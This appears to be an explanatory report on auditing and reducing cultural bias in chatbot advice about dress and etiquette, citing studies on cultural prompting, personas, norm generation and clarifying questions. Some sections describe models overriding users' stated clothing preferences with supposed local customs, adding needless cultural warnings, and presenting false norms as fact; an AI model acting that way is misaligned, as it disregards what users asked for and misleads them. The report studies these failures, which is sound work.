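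Before collecting the AI's answers, the auditor surveys 50 people in each city, of different ages, religions and incomes. For each occasion, they rate how formally someone should dress from 1 to 7, mark which features on a list would be out of place (black, bare shoulders, jeans and so on) and describe what they would wear. The auditor keeps the full distribution of responses, so if 20 of the 50 people object to black, a black outfit is recorded as acceptable to 60% of them rather than as wrong.

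An LLM judge then records the formality and features of each recommended outfit. Local raters do the same for 60 answers per city, split between the languages, and the auditor calculates kappa for each city and language separately. If the judge agrees well with the raters in English but poorly in Yoruba, people should score all the Yoruba answers.

**Does the advice suit local people?** An outfit's fit is the share of local raters who marked none of its features as out of place. Fit will be lower wherever people disagree more, so the auditor compares the AI's outfits with the ones that local people chose for themselves:

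**Shortfall = average fit of local people's outfits − average fit of the AI's outfits**

Suppose that in Chicago local people's outfits average 94% and the AI's average 91%, a shortfall of 3 points. In Lagos the figures are 85% and 66%, a shortfall of 19 points. The AI's shortfall is therefore 16 points larger in Lagos than in Chicago.

To measure how much wording alone affects the results, the auditor calculates each city's shortfall separately for each paraphrase. If changing the paraphrase moves a city's result by up to 5 points, a 4-point difference between cities means little. The auditor would count a 16-point difference as bias if it appeared under all five paraphrases and didn't come from just two or three occasions, but wouldn't count recommending different clothes in Lagos and Chicago as bias.

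To find the chatbot's default culture, the auditor scores the 100 answers to prompts that name no country against the judgments of the raters in every city. If the shortfall is 4 points in Chicago, 12 in São Paulo and 27 in Lagos, the default is closest to the United States among the six countries tested. This default would count as bias if the differences between cities exceeded the noise floor and the chatbot presented its advice as suitable anywhere. The auditor separately counts replies in which the chatbot asks where the event is or states which country it is assuming, because those replies handle the missing information well.

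**Does the model exaggerate or understate differences?** This uses the formality ratings. For a wedding, the averages might be:

| City | Local raters | AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| E | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| F | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The standard deviation is 1.11 for the raters and 0.48 for the AI, so the compression ratio is 0.48 ÷ 1.11, or 0.43. Pattern accuracy, the correlation between the columns, is .90. The AI ranks the cities nearly correctly but understates the differences between them by more than half. A ratio well below 1 on most of the 20 occasions, under every paraphrase, would count as bias. A ratio near 1 would be reassuring only if pattern accuracy were also high. With just six cities, a correlation below about .81 on one occasion could easily arise by chance, so the auditor should average the correlations over all 20.

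Average error alone would be a misleading measure of how well models match a country's values. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ten models across 20 countries. The models seemed to match India's values best, mainly because India is close to the global average. The researchers therefore divided each country's distance from the average by the models' error, so a model that always gave the global average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for those countries the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers.

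In the wedding example, the AI's error is 0.5 in City C and 1.0 in City F. Using the six-city average of 4.75 as the answer would give errors of 0.25 in C and 1.75 in F. Dividing these by the AI's errors gives ratios of 0.5 and 1.75. The AI has apparently learned something about F and nothing useful about C. The guest in F still gets the worse advice, so the auditor should report both the error and the ratio.

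**Does the model override people because of their country?** The stated preference for each occasion is the same in every city. The auditor leaves out occasions on which fewer than 80% of local raters accept the preferred outfit, since the chatbot may then have good reason to object. For the rest:

**Over-adaptation rate = answers that replace the preferred outfit with a supposed local custom ÷ all remaining answers**

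If 18 occasions remain in Lagos and yield 90 answers, and the chatbot replaces the suit with traditional dress in 27 of them, the replacement rate is 30%. If the rate in Chicago is 5%, the extra 25 points would count as bias, provided they exceed the noise floor. If the rate is 30% in both cities, the chatbot has a general problem following what users say, not a cultural bias.

The auditor should publish these rules before collecting the answers. Khan and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, because a researcher with enough formats to choose from can find almost any result. The auditor should also rerun the same requests whenever the chatbot changes. Surveying 300 people is most of the expense, and their ratings should stay useful longer than the model does.

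## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

If a chatbot's dress advice suits Chicago better than Lagos, an auditor can first try the easiest remedy, telling the model where the user or the event is. Other remedies, which range from translating the request to training a second model, take more work.

### Naming a country

Cultural prompting means naming a country in the prompt or telling the model to answer as someone from there. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which cover topics such as respect for authority. They asked each question first with no country and then for each of 107 countries and territories, telling the model it was "an average human being" who was born and lived there.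 The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from people's answers on the map:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o closer to people's values in 71% of the countries and territories, including Jordan, where its default had been furthest off. The match worsened most in a few places, mainly European countries whose values the default already matched. In Finland, the default was very close, at a distance of 0.20, but the prompt left GPT-4o as far from real Finns as the default had been from countries on average.

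Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultual Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open models. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name reduced the average distance for all five, by 29% to 56%. The researchers then used a program that rewrites the prompt many times and keeps the version whose answers come closest to the survey results. On countries not used to choose the prompt, the program's best set-up beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models. Llama 4's distance fell from 2.01 to 0.82, but Llama 3.3's rose from 0.97 to 1.35. The program was optimised and tested on the same ten questions, so the gains may not carry over to practical advice, such as advice about a wedding.

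Results also depend on the survey questions. Luther and Brown asked models about work and values, and found that telling them to answer as French people moved their answers 14% further from France overall. All eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. The CultureLens tests showed that country cues are more dependable for customs.

Users often reveal their country without naming it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a test that changed only details in a conversation, such as whether the shopping site was Fnac (France), Flipkart (India) or Coupang (South Korea). With more of these cues, the models' answers differed more between countries on questions like whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. These questions have no agreed answer, so the test can't show whether the models adapted correctly.

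### Using the local language or a local persona

Writing prompts in the local language has mixed effects. In the 90-society survey comparison, it made models' answers differ more between societies but did not consistently make them more accurate. It can also make cultural prompting less useful. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that naming the United States or China reduced models' distance from those countries by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese. One reason may be that GPT-4.1 already matched China well when asked in Chinese.

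A bilingual user who switches languages could get different health advice as well as different etiquette advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models prompted in English rather than Chinese judged the same symptoms of depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend that a friend see a therapist.

A common shortcut is to have the model answer in English as a native speaker of another language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this produces the same advice as using the language itself. They took 600 questions from an English-language forum about dealing with other people, split equally between work, friends, relationships and family. A translation model put the questions into 12 languages, including Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Eight models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus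 4.6, then answered in two ways:

- **Native language:** The model read the question and answered it in Korean, for example. The answer was then translated into English for scoring.
- **Persona:** The model read the question in English and answered in English as a "native Korean speaker".

One question was about a boyfriend who responds to any criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested saying, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack." With the Korean persona, the advice was to demand that he take responsibility.

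Across all the questions, the persona answers contained more positive and friendly words. But GPT-4o rated them less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. They also gave less help with solving the problem, planning what to do and thinking through the consequences, especially for questions about work and friends.

In a separate task, the models chose one of three responses to each dilemma. They could confront the person or go to someone in authority, redirect the conflict (through compromise or mediation, for example), or disengage. These are the percentages for each choice:

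| | English, no persona | Native language | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1 | 28.8 | 32.3 |
| Redirect | 52.0 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| Disengage | 13.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Compared with the English default, using the native language lowered the rate of confrontation in the advice by 5.3 percentage points. The persona lowered it by 1.8 points, about a third as much.

The main patterns held when Won and Hu reworded the persona, left out poorly translated questions and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate a sample of the answers. The translation check covered only the questions, but the native-language answers were also translated before scoring, which could have made them sound more formal. Translating the answers can't explain the difference in the models' choices, because the models picked from three fixed options.

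The study didn't compare either method with advice from real speakers, so although it shows that a persona is a poor substitute for using the language, it doesn't show which gives better advice. A persona can also be very broad, since a "native Spanish speaker" could come from Madrid or Lima.

### Supplying the custom

A developer can put a custom in the prompt instead of relying on the model to recall it. *NORMCRAFT* automates this with two models. A "norm generator" takes the user's request and lists customs that might apply, and a "responder" uses the request and those customs to write the advice. Only the generator needs training, so developers can use it with many responders.

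The training began with 610 customs from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into 1,290 scenarios in which someone has yet to act, follows the custom or breaks it. For the Indonesian custom of not opening gifts immediately, the host might have just received a present, put it aside or torn it open. The generator learned to write the same custom for all three, so it had to identify the relevant custom whatever the host did.

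The researchers tested the system with two scores:

**Coverage = answers with at least one claim that matches the reference norm ÷ all answers**

**Faithfulness = average share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norm**

If an answer about sunscreen makes four claims about local customs and one matches, it counts fully towards coverage but scores 25% for faithfulness. The table gives results for a small Qwen responder on 483 questions from *SafeWorld*, as percentages:

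| Source of the customs in the prompt | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Keyword search of the training customs | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| Trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 |

Most of the gain in coverage came from having a model write down the customs first, not from training it. An untrained generator achieved 20.3 points of the 24.4-point gain. The generator was also about twice the size of the responder, so it may just have contained more knowledge. When two people scored answers to 50 of the questions, the untrained generator with three examples did about as well as the trained one (75% coverage compared with 73%), so a developer might get much of the benefit without training.

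Training mattered more on a second set of 1,885 requests for advice. The trained generator raised faithfulness from 17.2% to 28.1% and left coverage at about 81%, while the untrained generator given examples reduced coverage to 75%. Keyword search reduced it to 45%, probably because many of the customs it found were irrelevant to the request.

The trained generator improved the *SafeWorld* scores of all 14 responders tested, but generally helped smaller models most. On a multiple-choice test, the score of the largest responder, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Leading models may therefore gain less. The scores measure agreement with a reference norm, not whether the advice suits the user. The customs used for training came from the PACT benchmark, so the generator can reproduce mistakes in PACT's sources.

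False customs are the main danger, because the generator doesn't indicate its confidence and the responder has no dedicated way to resolve conflicts. In Arif and colleagues' tests, models given a false norm presented their advice as the custom of the named country at least 93% of the time. Among the answers that didn't match the real custom, only 5% to 14% expressed any doubt. Training on false norms made models harder to mislead. A simpler precaution would be to label generated customs as unconfirmed, since models were less likely to follow norms presented as hearsay, but the label might also make them give true customs less weight.

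### Asking the user first

When a user asks what to wear to a wedding without saying where it is, the chatbot could ask for the location. No published test seems to measure how often chatbots ask about place, religion or personal preference before giving advice on dress or manners. The closest evidence comes from factual questions.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One question was when *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018, which depends on whether the user means the American or British broadcast. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer them, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

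The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models tested are also old, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the newest. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask for clarification, so a chatbot that searches the web for wedding customs may answer more confidently about a country the user never mentioned.

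A model may need to ask more than one question. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models had to discover one to three hidden preferences about topics such as shopping and restaurants, asking one question at a time. With more preferences to find, they generally needed more turns and succeeded less often. A wedding guest who covers her hair, can't wear heels and has little money has three constraints to discover, so her case would be fairly hard.

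Questions also take up the user's time. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats "over-probing" as a failure. In one example, a user asks where to hold a dinner and adds, "You have what you need," but the assistant asks whether the venue should allow guests to bring their own wine.

A reasonable rule is for the chatbot to ask a question only when the answer would change its advice. Advice about a wedding usually depends on the location, so the chatbot would ask where it is. For a job interview at a bank, it could recommend a suit, name the country it is assuming and invite a correction, so that users have advice they can act on even if they never reply.

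### What developers' rules cover

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI writes in the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that localisation "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level", except to comply with the law. ChatGPT can therefore adapt its advice on wedding clothes to Nigeria, but local custom doesn't justify breaking a higher principle. The rule doesn't specify whose customs the model should assume when the user names no country. OpenAI encourages companies that build products on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it, so a travel app could adapt its advice more heavily.

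*Claude's constitution* applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Publishing such a document makes a developer's aims easier to examine, but it doesn't make them culturally neutral, and auditors still have to test what the model does. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups of people write these constitutions, so the resulting models may reflect those groups' perspectives.

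### Too many warnings, too much adaptation

A model that is made to detect more cultural problems usually also gives more unnecessary warnings. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 requests contain a cultural problem. A model that detects 20% of the problems and wrongly warns about 1% of the harmless requests gives 4 useful warnings and about 10 unnecessary ones. If training raises these rates to 80% and 5%, the model gives 16 useful warnings and 49 unnecessary ones.

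The second model prevents four times as many mistakes, but three quarters of its warnings are still pointless, and users may stop reading them. Developers could make this less likely by warning only about mistakes that would cause real offence or break the law, and by keeping each warning to one sentence.

Adapting more to a culture increases the risk of stereotyping. Tao and colleagues, for example, prompt the model to answer as an average person would, and a model that does so scores higher on their measure. For advice, telling the model about the event is safer than giving it a national persona. A user who writes "The wedding is in Jaipur, and I'd like to wear trousers" tells the model which customs matter without implying that they are the user's own. *NORMCRAFT* recommends letting users challenge a generated norm and decline advice based on it. A woman who never wears saris could then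 delete "female guests wear saris" before the model writes its answer.
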